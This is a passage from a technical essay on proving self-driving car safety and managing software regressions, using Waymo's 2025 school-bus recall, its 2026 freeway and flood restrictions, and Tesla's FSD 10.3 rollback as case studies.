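
Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in one mile and R = 1 − F the chance of getting through that mile without one. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than F is

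C = 1 − R^n

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the 3/p rule, with p as the death rate per mile, self-driving cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher.

Showing an improvement is much harder. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the lower rate of the cars, the required distance for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success is

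n = λ₁ · [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

For a 20% improvement, this comes to more than 11 billion miles. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 500 years to drive that far. Injuries are more common, so showing a 20% improvement in reported injuries would take 161 million miles.

The 100-car fleet that Kalra and Paddock assumed now seems tiny. In a December 2025 mailing-list exchange, Derek Jones objected that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles, another of the study's totals, in 14 years. Strigini replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before mass operation, and that a small fleet is a fair assumption at that stage.

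Waymo now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months and 11 billion would take 55 years. A fleet five times as large could cover 275 million miles in a little over three months. But these times apply only if the system stays the same throughout, and a company that retrains every few weeks will replace each release long before it has driven that far.

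### Does an update reset the count?

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that every software update can make past crash data less useful for predicting future safety. The school-bus failures illustrate his concern and show why total mileage is not a good guide to rare skills. If the failures were new in autumn 2025, the reassuring miles before them were driven by different software. If they were older, those miles had not revealed the problem or led to a fix.

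In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) say that full-scale road testing before each update would probably be unaffordable. They also explain why a large store of recorded driving can miss many dangers. An event that happens on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 million miles of recordings. If there are 1,000 kinds of such events, about 370 will be missing, and a fleet driving 4 million miles a week will encounter those missing kinds about 15 times a week in total.

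Earlier releases still provide some evidence about a new one, because they share much of its data, design and surrounding software. Engineers can also test the new release directly in simulation. Waymo argues from its June 2026 results that safety stayed consistent as it expanded into harder environments. That gives some reason to expect the next release to have a similar overall crash rate, but it is much weaker evidence about how that release will handle trams.

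Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, calculate how much old evidence can help. Suppose an assessor has confidence φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, no matter how safe the old one was. After a practically unlimited number of faultless trips by the old version and n by the new one, the lowest justified confidence that the new version meets its target is

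c = φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p_r)^n]

Here p_r is the highest acceptable failure rate, and ε is a stricter rate that the assessor already has some confidence in. Before the new version has driven, n is zero and c equals φ. Even unlimited driving by the old version therefore can't raise confidence in the new version above the confidence that the change did no harm.

Suppose φ is 90%, p_r is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000. Confidence starts at 90%, reaches about 96% after 1,000 faultless trips by the new version, and exceeds 99% after 3,000. Starting at 90% reduces the driving needed, but only if that figure is defensible.

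The assumption fits some changes well. If engineers add an independent safety monitor that can only prevent failures, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. Retraining does not ensure this. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues themselves note that a change made to improve performance need not improve safety, and a release meant to shorten waits behind vans is a change of that kind.

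With a vaguer belief that new versions are usually no worse, more faultless driving by the old version can, beyond some point, even lower the justified confidence in the new one. This is because the belief doesn't rule out that the change did harm in just those cases where the old version was very safe.

Salako and Muhammad describe using early driving to justify later driving, a method called confidence bootstrapping. A company starts small and uses each period of safe operation to support a cautious prediction about the next. But *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) concludes that phased deployment and building confidence by accumulating miles won't work as people hope, and it calls safety testing without a driver unsafe.

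*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* suggests that a company first use simulation, test tracks and supervised driving to decide whether a trial is reasonable, then monitor the driverless cars closely and withdraw them if incidents are too frequent. According to the essay, new software will always arrive before the old version has driven enough miles to be proven safe. This is a good policy for common failures, but a short trial gives little protection against the loss of a skill that the cars seldom need.

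### Getting more evidence from a small group

A company can do better than give the release to a random 2% of cars and wait. Suppose all the trams are in one city that accounts for 2% of the fleet's driving. The fleet meets a tram at a stop once every 200,000 miles overall, and the new release fails 30% of the time. Here is how several approaches compare, assuming that monitoring notices every failure:

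| Approach | Chance of a warning | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random 2% of driving for one week | 6% | Probably no tram encounter |
| Random 2% for eight weeks | 38% | Delays useful improvements |
| Half the cars in the tram city for one week | 78% | Concentrates the risk in one city |
| Random 2% for one week, with near misses ten times as common as failures | 45% | Some faults produce no near misses |
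| Ten staged tram encounters | 97% | Staged scenes may differ from real ones |

Choosing cars by exposure is very effective here. Half the cars in the tram city account for only 1% of the fleet's driving, but they meet about five trams a week. The other half can stay on the old release for comparison. The people in that city bear all the risk of the trial, so the company should already have good evidence from simulation and test tracks that the new release is safe.

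Near misses can provide an earlier warning than crashes. A car might start to pull around a tram and then stop, or leave too little room for a passenger. Koopman and Wagner recommend tracking near misses because a company can correct the cause before enough crashes accumulate to show a trend. But engineers need to check that the near misses come from the same weakness that would cause the crashes. A car that has lost the skill may drive past every tram without pausing or braking hard, so counting those events could miss the problem.

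Instead of waiting for encounters to happen, the company could stage them. It could put a tram or a convincing stand-in on a closed road, have trained staff play the passengers, and vary the angle, lighting and timing. If the staged scenes trigger the fault only half as often as real streets do, about 20 runs would give the same 95% chance of revealing it as 10 real encounters. Those runs would take much less work than 2 million miles of driving.

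A company can stage encounters with trams, or choose cars that often meet them, only if somebody has thought to check how the new release handles trams. Longer rollout stages and general measures of near misses can reveal lost skills that nobody anticipated. A company therefore has reason to keep some cars on the old release even after most of the fleet has the new one, and to continue comparing the two through a winter and a school term.

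## The Waymo school-bus fault of August 2025

In autumn 2025, a fault much like the invented tram error reached Waymo's whole driverless fleet. Cars stopped for school buses, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm (a folding stop sign on its side) was still out. Children may be crossing the road when a bus shows these signals, and every US state requires drivers to stop, according to CBS News. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars that December. Its filing with NHTSA, recall 25E084, is the best public record of how a regression spread through a robot fleet.

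### How a stopped car came to drive on

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. If a car is standing where a bus needs to go, the car moves out of the way. The feature depends on predicting what the bus is about to do, because a car can only block a bus that is trying to move.

The August 20, 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. It then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

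This can happen without any change to the feature itself. In a hypothetical example, a car moves whenever the software puts the chance that it is blocking a bus above 50%. For a bus letting children off, the old prediction method gives 20%, so the car waits, but the new one gives 60%, so the car moves.

The cars could still recognize a school bus and stop for it. The fault arose because the new predictions worked badly with the existing feature for priority vehicles. Engineers who tested the two separately might have found nothing wrong, since the predictions could have been more accurate on average and the feature had not changed.

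Waymo's remedy was to rank staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out above getting out of the way. The filing doesn't mention a correction to the predictions. If the predictions are still wrong about some buses, the error could affect other maneuvers, though the new priority should keep it from causing a car to pass a school bus.

Koopman asked whether the school-bus failures were new or had been there all along. Waymo stated in its filing that this fault appeared only with the August 20 release. It was therefore a regression, and comparing the old and new releases could in principle have caught it.

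### From release to recall

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Date of the driverless release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| September 22 | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the bus retracts its stop arm |
| September 25 | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
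| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
| October (no day given) | Waymo's engineers identify the cause and write a fix |
| October 30 | The Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the hotfix on all affected cars in increments |
| November 14 | Last of the 12 citations |
| December 2 | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
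| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo's own monitoring detected the September 22 event, which didn't lead to a citation. The filing doesn't include the date when anyone recognized the event's significance. Waymo decided to issue a hotfix 38 days after the event, and the last car received it 56 days after the event.

People outside the company had also noticed the problem. According to NHTSA, on the same date, September 22, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. Waymo describes its first known event differently, so these may be separate incidents. NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, given how many miles the fleet was driving.

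The engineers found the cause while analyzing a rise in how often cars passed school buses with the stop arm out. To its credit, Waymo must therefore have been tracking such events, but it is unclear whether this analysis began before the Atlanta report or because of it. A "rise" also implies that this sometimes happened before August, so a single event would not have revealed a regression.

### What Waymo left out of the filing

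About four weeks passed between the release date and broad deployment, which would fit a staged rollout. But the filing doesn't include the size of any group, the cities that went first, the conditions for expanding or any simulation results. In it, Waymo mentions "successful validation" of the hotfix but doesn't describe the tests or say whether it had ever tested the August release with a simulated school bus.

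The filing also does not give the number of cars that passed a bus without a citation or the number of stopped buses the fleet encountered. Without these numbers, nobody outside Waymo can calculate how often the release failed.

It is also unclear whether retraining was involved, because Waymo refers only to changes in the "method" of prediction, which could mean a retrained model, a new model design or rewritten code. A retrained model is plausible because much of Waymo's software is learned. Still, the case is better evidence of how a regression gets through a release process than of how retraining causes one.

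The day after the recall decision, NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the missing information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which software version was running in each incident, and what relevant simulations and tests had found. It also asked for every related software change since March 2020 and which vehicles had received it. An engineer would need to answer similar questions to find out where the release process failed. Waymo had until January 20, 2026 to reply, but even the total number of incidents is still confidential.

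### Would a small first group have revealed it?

The 12 citations fell within 51 days. At NHTSA's estimate of about 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 14.6 million miles in that time, which gives

12 / 14.6 ≈ 0.8 citations per million miles

Suppose Waymo had first given the release to 5% of the fleet for three weeks. Those cars would have driven 300,000 miles and received an average of about 0.25 citations. The chance of no citations is e^(−0.25), or 78%, so a company relying on citations to reveal the fault would probably have expanded the release.

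An error in the mileage estimate would not change this result if the fleet's weekly mileage was steady. The group does 5% of the driving for three of the 7.3 weeks, so its expected number of citations is 12 · 0.05 · 3/7.3 ≈ 0.25. It would have needed about 36 weeks, most of a school year, to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one citation.

However, citations undercount the events. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but it found its cases by reviewing old video after the Atlanta incident, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Citations issued that way could have arrived well after a three-week canary stage ended.

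Waymo's cars record their own encounters, so the company could detect the fault much more reliably than by counting citations. If the cars illegally passed ten school buses for every citation and Waymo's software flagged every case, the 5% group would average 2.5 events in three weeks, and the chance of seeing none would fall from 78% to 8%.

Waymo said its cars encountered school buses thousands of times a week (Education Week, 2026). If the figure was 3,000 a week, the 12 citations amount to one for every 1,800 encounters. The canary group would have met about 450 buses in three weeks and might have handled nearly all of them correctly. Stops for school buses were common enough for engineers to measure, but the combination of circumstances that triggered the fault was much rarer.

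The timing was favorable in Austin, where the school year began on August 19, the day before the release, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

The choice of city could have mattered too. Austin and Atlanta had documented violations, but Los Angeles school officials told Education Week that they had none. The filing doesn't list where the citations occurred, so assume that Austin and Atlanta had 15% of the fleet's driving and all 12 citations. A group of the same size confined to those two cities would then receive an average of 1.6 citations, and its chance of receiving at least one would be about 81%, instead of 22%.

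### Violations after the fix

The violations continued after the hotfix. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a November 20 letter from the Austin Independent School District, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. One car drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

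Five of the 19 incidents came after Waymo told the district in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place. The latest of the five was on November 14, and Waymo didn't finish installing the hotfix until November 17, so they don't prove that the hotfix failed. But if the district took the letter to mean that the cars were already fixed, it had good reason to feel misled.

A violation on December 1 is harder to explain because every affected car had the hotfix by then. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, and students were boarding, when a Waymo car passed it, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The district's total reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

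That makes five violations in a little over eight weeks after the hotfix. Excluding about three weeks of holidays, the rate was just under one per school week, compared with 1.5 before. If the old rate had continued, the district would have expected about eight violations in the same time, with an 18% chance of five or fewer. The hotfix didn't stop all the violations, and Austin's numbers for these weeks aren't enough to tell whether it reduced them.

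There was probably more than one fault. In some of the videos described in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the car stopped briefly and then went around the bus, as the recall describes. In others, the car drove past the bus's first stop arm, braked abruptly alongside the bus, and then passed the second arm. Those cars may have detected the bus or its signals too late, because a conflict over blocking the bus doesn't explain why they failed to stop in time.

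The citation counts also support this. Waymo links 12 citations to the recalled behavior, but Austin alone had 19 violations by November 14. At least seven of those must have had another cause, happened before September 25, or been missing from Waymo's count. Education Week also reported nine violations in Atlanta over a period that started in May, three months before the faulty release.

Waymo seems to have considered a recognition problem as well. In early December it took two cars to a district parking lot and spent four hours testing them around seven buses from different manufacturers. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin for *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo described the work as collecting data on light patterns and conditions. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation head, complained to School Transportation News that two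 or three more violations followed. His frustration is understandable, but new recordings can't change how a car drives until engineers use them to develop, test and install another release.

### The request to stay off the road

In its November letter, the district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka then asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA, in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. The Safety Board chose a recall eight days later, but Waymo kept its service running. The company believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

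Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. His estimate doesn't directly conflict with Waymo's claim, because Waymo was describing its cars after the update and Koopman was judging its whole record. Neither gave the figures needed to check the comparison.

Austin's school district had mailed more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds since August, according to NewsNation, and Waymo's 19 were about 0.3% of the total. Whether Waymo's cars did worse than other drivers depends on their share of the traffic that met these buses. If that share was 0.3%, they did about as well as everyone else, but if it was 0.03%, they did ten times worse. Waymo could work out its share from its own logs and the city's traffic counts.

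A district police official complained to The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers seldom reoffend after a ticket, while "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because a fleet meets far more buses than any one person. But Waymo's cars keep the same fault until the company finds the cause and installs new software, whereas a ticketed driver can change by the next morning. That makes a temporary limit on service more reasonable than it would be for most human offenders. Koopman also mentions less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep them away from buses.

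### A wrong answer from Michigan

No test of the driving model alone would reveal the cause of one of the later violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but doesn't regulate companies.

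Just before eight in the morning on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and there was no crash.

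The car initially responded better than the human drivers around it. Its software apparently couldn't determine whether the bus's signals were active, which again suggests a recognition problem, and a remote worker then made the wrong decision. The hotfix prioritized staying still over getting out of the way, but that doesn't help if a remote worker tells the system that the bus has no active signals.

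Even a small rate of human error matters at this scale. If cars encountered 3,000 school buses a week, sent a question about one in ten of them, and workers got 1% of the answers wrong, there would be three wrong answers a week. Waymo could require a second worker to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or have the car wait until the bus moves. Both would cause some unnecessary delays, but that seems acceptable near children.

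In its December request, more than a month before this case, NHTSA had asked about the role of remote workers. The NTSB is investigating the January incident along with other violations in Austin. It later added a March 25 violation, in which a car passed a bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take one to two years.

### The federal query of November 2026

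On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the hotfix was an adequate remedy. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents. It has not concluded that the hotfix failed, but it could ask for another recall if it reaches that conclusion.

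The fact that most incidents came after the hotfix is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period after the hotfix was longer. About nine weeks passed between the broad deployment in mid-September and November 17, and there were roughly 16 school weeks from then until the end of March. At a constant weekly rate, 64% of the incidents would have come after the hotfix.

For those 16 weeks to contain more incidents than the nine before them, the later weekly rate must have been more than 9/16, or 56%, of the earlier one. Based on these dates, the hotfix and any other changes by March cut weekly incidents by less than half. This limit is rough because NHTSA may have counted incidents from before September or after March, and by winter more people were looking for them. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per mile could have fallen further. But incidents clearly continued after November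 17.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The site, which reports on AI incidents, said it could not check the claim.

Excluding the summer holiday, there were about 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November. At its earlier rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in that time. If the claim of zero violations is right, the new rate is below about 0.15 a week with 95% confidence, a reduction of at least 90% that luck can't plausibly explain.

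Other explanations are still possible, such as the district issuing citations more slowly or Waymo routing its cars away from buses. Waymo's short statement doesn't identify the improvements. If better driving is the reason, most of the benefit probably came from changes after the November hotfix, since violations continued through the winter.

### Which safeguard could have caught the fault

A closed-loop simulation of the complete driving system probably had the best chance of catching the original fault before the software carried any passengers. The scenario would have had to continue until the bus retracted its stop arm. A test that ended once the car had stopped would have passed the faulty release, because the car made its mistake after stopping. Engineers would also have needed to vary the car's position so that in some runs it appeared to be in the way.

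Log replay would have been particularly useful here, despite its weaknesses elsewhere. The correct behavior at a stopped school bus is to stay put, so the recording remains realistic until the new release drives off, which is the failure engineers are looking for. Waymo could have run both releases on recorded school-bus encounters from the previous spring.

Engineers could have tested for the fault without guessing its trigger in advance. If it appeared in only one of every 1,800 encounters, simulating about 5,400 different encounters would give a 95% chance of finding it. At 30 seconds each, ten computers could run them in four and a half hours. The real failure rate was probably higher than the citations suggest, in which case fewer simulations would be needed. Waymo may have run tests like these without reproducing the fault, or its reviewers may have seen a failure and misjudged it.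 The public record doesn't show which.

Shadow mode would have suited this fault for much the same reason. The new release would have chosen to go while the old one kept the car stopped, and engineers could have recognized the mistake without knowing what happened next. Two weeks of shadow mode across the whole fleet would have covered about 4 million miles. Even if such disagreements were only as frequent as the citations, there would have been a 96% chance of at least one. This assumes that the cars had enough computing power to run both releases and that engineers had a filter for disagreements near school buses.

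An ordinary promotion gate would have been much weaker. As in the tram example, a car that drives smoothly past a school bus can meet most of the gate's conditions, and none of these cars hit anyone. To catch the fault, the gate would need to count passed school buses separately and compare the rate with the old release's. Waymo's engineers eventually found the cause by investigating a rise in such events, but by then the whole fleet was running the release.

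Change impact analysis could also have helped, because the fault followed a dependency that engineers could trace. The feature for priority vehicles used the predictions and could override a stop for a school bus. Tracing those links would have given engineers a reason to retest how the car handled school buses, even if the prediction change had nothing to do with them. But they would have had the same reason to retest most of the car's other driving.

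## Rollback, urgent fixes and limits on operation

A single release introduced the school-bus fault, so Waymo could in principle have returned its cars to the previous release, but it wrote a hotfix instead. Companies often choose a hotfix over a rollback, even though a rollback seems simpler.

### How a robot returns to an earlier release

A common design gives the robot's computer two storage areas, A and B, each big enough for a complete release. A robotaxi running the old release from A can download the van release into B while it keeps working. The computer then checks the file's digital signature, which proves that the company made the file and nobody has altered it since.

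Once the car has parked, it restarts from B. A small program called the boot loader runs first and allows B, say, three attempts. During each attempt, the computer checks that the cameras and lidar respond, and that the model loads and gives the expected output for a stored test image quickly enough. If all of this succeeds, the computer marks B as good. After three failures or crashes, the boot loader goes back to A.

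The old release stays in A after a successful update, so the company can switch the car back to it days later with a restart and no download. The next update will overwrite A, so if the company wants to go back two releases, it has to send the older one again.

The health check only catches a release that won't run properly. If a retrained model starts up normally but no longer waits for trams, people watching the fleet have to notice the problem and order the rollback.

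Security makes rollback harder. An old release may contain a weakness that a later one removed, and because its signature is still valid, an attacker could install it to restore the weakness. Many computers prevent this by storing the lowest version number they will accept, and that number can only go up. If the company raises it as soon as it installs the van release, the computers will reject the old release. To keep rollback possible, the company can wait to raise the number until it trusts the new release, or sign the old software again under a higher number.

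The old release also has to work with everything else that has changed. Suppose the van release came with a new map format that marks loading bays. The old release can't read the new map, and the old map lacks last week's road closures. The new release may also have converted the car's camera settings to a format that the old one can't read, and a car built last month may have a camera that the old model never trained with. Engineers need to keep matching sets of software, maps and settings, and to practice restoring them before an emergency. The UN rule on restoring old software covers only failed installations, so companies have to prepare for other rollbacks without being required to.

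### Why companies often choose something else

A successful rollback also brings back any problems the new release had fixed. Suppose the old release caused two dangerous events per million miles at junctions, and the new release fixed that problem but causes 0.8 dangerous events per million miles at tram stops. In a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, a rollback would replace about three dangerous events a week with eight. It could still be the right choice if the events at tram stops were much more likely to kill someone.

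A hotfix keeps the improvements, but engineers have to find the cause of the fault before they can write one. To restrict operation, they only need to know roughly where or when the fault occurs. The company could remove streets with tram stops from its cars' routes the same afternoon. If all the trams are in one city with 2% of the fleet's driving, the company would lose at most 2% of its service, and the other cities could keep the new release.

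A restriction fails if engineers misjudge what triggers the fault. They might bar the cars from streets with trams and later find that the cars also drive past stopped buses. A rollback would fix the fault even if nobody understood the cause, as long as the old release handled both trams and buses correctly.

### Tesla's version 10.3

Tesla used nearly all of these responses in one weekend in October 2021. Before it released version 10.3 of FSD, Musk said on Twitter that internal testers had found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights and that Tesla was working on a fix. But testing missed another fault.

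Tesla sent the software to early-access owners late on Saturday, October 23, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. The cause was a communication fault between two computer chips. One chip slept while the parked car was in Sentry Mode, which watches for intruders, or in a standby mode for Summon, which lets the owner move the car remotely. When the car woke up, the chips could stop communicating. The neural networks on one chip then ran irregularly and sometimes gave other vehicles a negative speed, as if they were approaching.

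This was a regression in the software around the model, so testing the model alone would probably not have revealed it. A test on a car that engineers had driven all day might also have missed it, because the regression appeared only after the car woke from one of those modes.

Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On cars that had, it switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to the nearest available version, or both. Switching off automatic braking stopped the false alarms but also left those cars without it in a real emergency.

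By Sunday evening, engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a corrected release. They tested it overnight, and on Monday morning Tesla began installing it and turned the safety features back on. On Tuesday the company decided to issue a recall. It originally counted 11,704 cars but listed 11,728 in its December filing with NHTSA. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

Tesla caught the fault quickly in part because many owners had the release. In two days, it received 39 reports that were or might be related to the fault, about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, a canary group of 100 cars would have had a 28% chance of producing at least one report, and a group of 1,000 cars a 96% chance. The fault was also easy to trigger and hard for a driver to ignore.

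Clear public accounts of a rollback in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, whether for driving models or other robots. Waymo's filings on school buses, flooding and freeway construction describe restrictions and new software, but no return to an earlier release.

### Waymo's freeway closures

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The next day, the committee again restricted freeway driving until engineers had dealt with the root causes, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA.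 SFist (2026) reported that the suspension covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

Waymo could not rely on a rollback to fix the fault. The recall covered the cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver, and Waymo did not tie the fault to one release, so it had no earlier version that it knew to be safe. Restricting freeway driving removed the danger while engineers worked on new software.

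Waymo began installing that software on June 16, resumed some freeway driving on June 25 and updated the last car on June 29. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

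Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. After eight incidents since October 1, Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but on November 9 three more cars entered lanes closed with cones.

Waymo's filings list 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The fleet had grown in between, and a restriction was in force for part of the spring period, so these counts can't show how the rate per freeway mile changed. But they give little reason to think the June software solved the problem.

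The June software may have handled only some kinds of closure. Or a later release may have lost part of the improvement, which would make the autumn incidents a regression. Waymo could find out by running the June and October releases on the same recorded closures.

The California DMV restricted Waymo's permit on November 11. The department cited three cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). It also cited a car that tried the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the new incidents came after earlier "restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

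The department dates the Burlingame incident to November 5, but Waymo reported in its filing that three cars were in closed lanes on November 9. These could be separate incidents, or one of the dates could be wrong. The date matters because an incident before the November 6 update can't show whether the update worked.

Waymo then suspended freeway service everywhere, days after the department's decision, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. By then it also offered freeway service in Austin. Waymo should arguably have stopped everywhere at once, because a fault in shared software is as good a reason to stop in Phoenix as in San Francisco. It filed a recall on November 19 but was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

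A much narrower restriction might have prevented many of these events. Of the 24 entries in the filings, five were on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. If the cars in each group drove into the same closure, Waymo could have prevented 12 of the 24 entries, all but the first in each group, by blocking that stretch of road for the rest of the fleet as soon as the first car entered. To do this, Waymo would have had to recognize the first mistake within minutes.

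### When freeways could reopen

Before it lifts the ban, the department wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter. It has given no timeline. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

A short trial at full freeway service after reopening could show whether a new fix had made a large difference. If the three cars on November 9 count as one occasion, there were nine occasions in 40 days. At the same rate, full service would have only a 5% chance of going two weeks without another occasion, so two quiet weeks would be fairly good evidence of improvement. But a cautious company would reopen gradually, and with a tenth of the earlier freeway driving it would need about 19 quiet weeks for the same evidence.

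Waymo can shorten this by staging closures on its test track and sending supervised cars past real closures. It would need to vary the signs and cones, since the cars missed ramp signs in April and drove between cones in May.

### Flooded roads and hand signals

Waymo restricted its service even faster after a car encountered floodwater on April 20, 2026. The empty car, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo applied tighter weather limits and map changes to all 3,791 affected cars, keeping them off faster roads when and where the flood risk was higher, according to its filing with NHTSA.

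The recall covered all of Waymo's driverless systems as they operated before that day's changes, so here too Waymo had no known safe release to return to. The car had detected the water, which suggests that the repair had to change how it planned its response. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall on May 6, and NHTSA required it to describe the remedy in an amended report.

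The restriction could be only as effective as Waymo's flood predictions. A storm can flood an underpass that no map marks as risky, and a car that reaches the water still has the original fault. About a month after the first restriction, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, and SFist also mentioned problems with cars driving into flooded areas. Suspending service across whole cities is expensive, but Waymo doesn't have to predict which streets will flood.

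Waymo finished fixing a fault in how its cars responded to police hand signals before it filed the recall. According to Claims Journal, the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. A test in which the officer stays visible throughout would miss this fault.

The recall covers software older than a September 17 update, and Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 6. If the first cars received the update on September 17, the rollout took 50 days, about four times as long as the freeway update in June. A slower rollout gives engineers more time to notice new faults, but it leaves more cars on the old software, which may misread an officer's instructions.

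### Testing a hurried fix

The June freeway software shows why an urgent fix needs its own regression test. Giving construction zones more priority over other hazards could make a car worse at avoiding debris or a stalled truck. The cars also slowed down more readily after the update, which could be dangerous if they mistook a few stray cones for a construction zone. A fleet that drove 500,000 freeway miles a week and made this mistake once every 10,000 miles would slow unnecessarily in fast traffic 50 times a week. Engineers would therefore have to test open lanes and ordinary hazards as well as closures.

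The first step in testing a fix is to reproduce the fault on the release that has it. Tesla's engineers could trigger theirs at will, so a night of failed attempts to trigger it on the corrected version was good evidence that they had removed it. For a fault that appears in only one of every 1,000 simulated runs, engineers would need about 3,000 runs without the fault to be reasonably confident that the fix had helped.

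Teams also need to compare the release containing the fix with the current one on skills the fix should not have changed. Even a small overnight test suite of rare, dangerous situations could catch a serious mistake before the fix reaches a canary group.

Whether to spend another day on testing depends on how much harm the original fault is still causing. Let h be the chance that the fix contains a serious new fault, q the chance that another day of testing would find it, and H the number of dangerous events it would otherwise cause. Waiting is worthwhile if

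h · q · H > c

where c is the number of equally serious events the original fault would cause during that day. With h at 5%, q at 50% and H at 20, the left side is 0.5. If the original fault causes one event every two days, waiting and releasing are equally good. If an operating restriction prevents 90% of those events, c falls to 0.05 and engineers should clearly keep testing. Restricting service first therefore makes it easier to test the repair properly, though engineers can only guess at h and q.

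Tesla carried its correction forward into later releases, which is straightforward for ordinary code. But if a correction comes from retraining, the next round of training can undo it, so engineers need to keep the relevant training examples and test every later release for the original failure.

### How long detection and repair took

The time from release to detection is known only where the fault came from a particular release. In the other cases, time is measured from the first event in the recall filing, although earlier events may have occurred.

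| Fault | Release to first known event | First event to first restriction or withdrawal | First event to repair of all affected cars |
|---|---|---|---|
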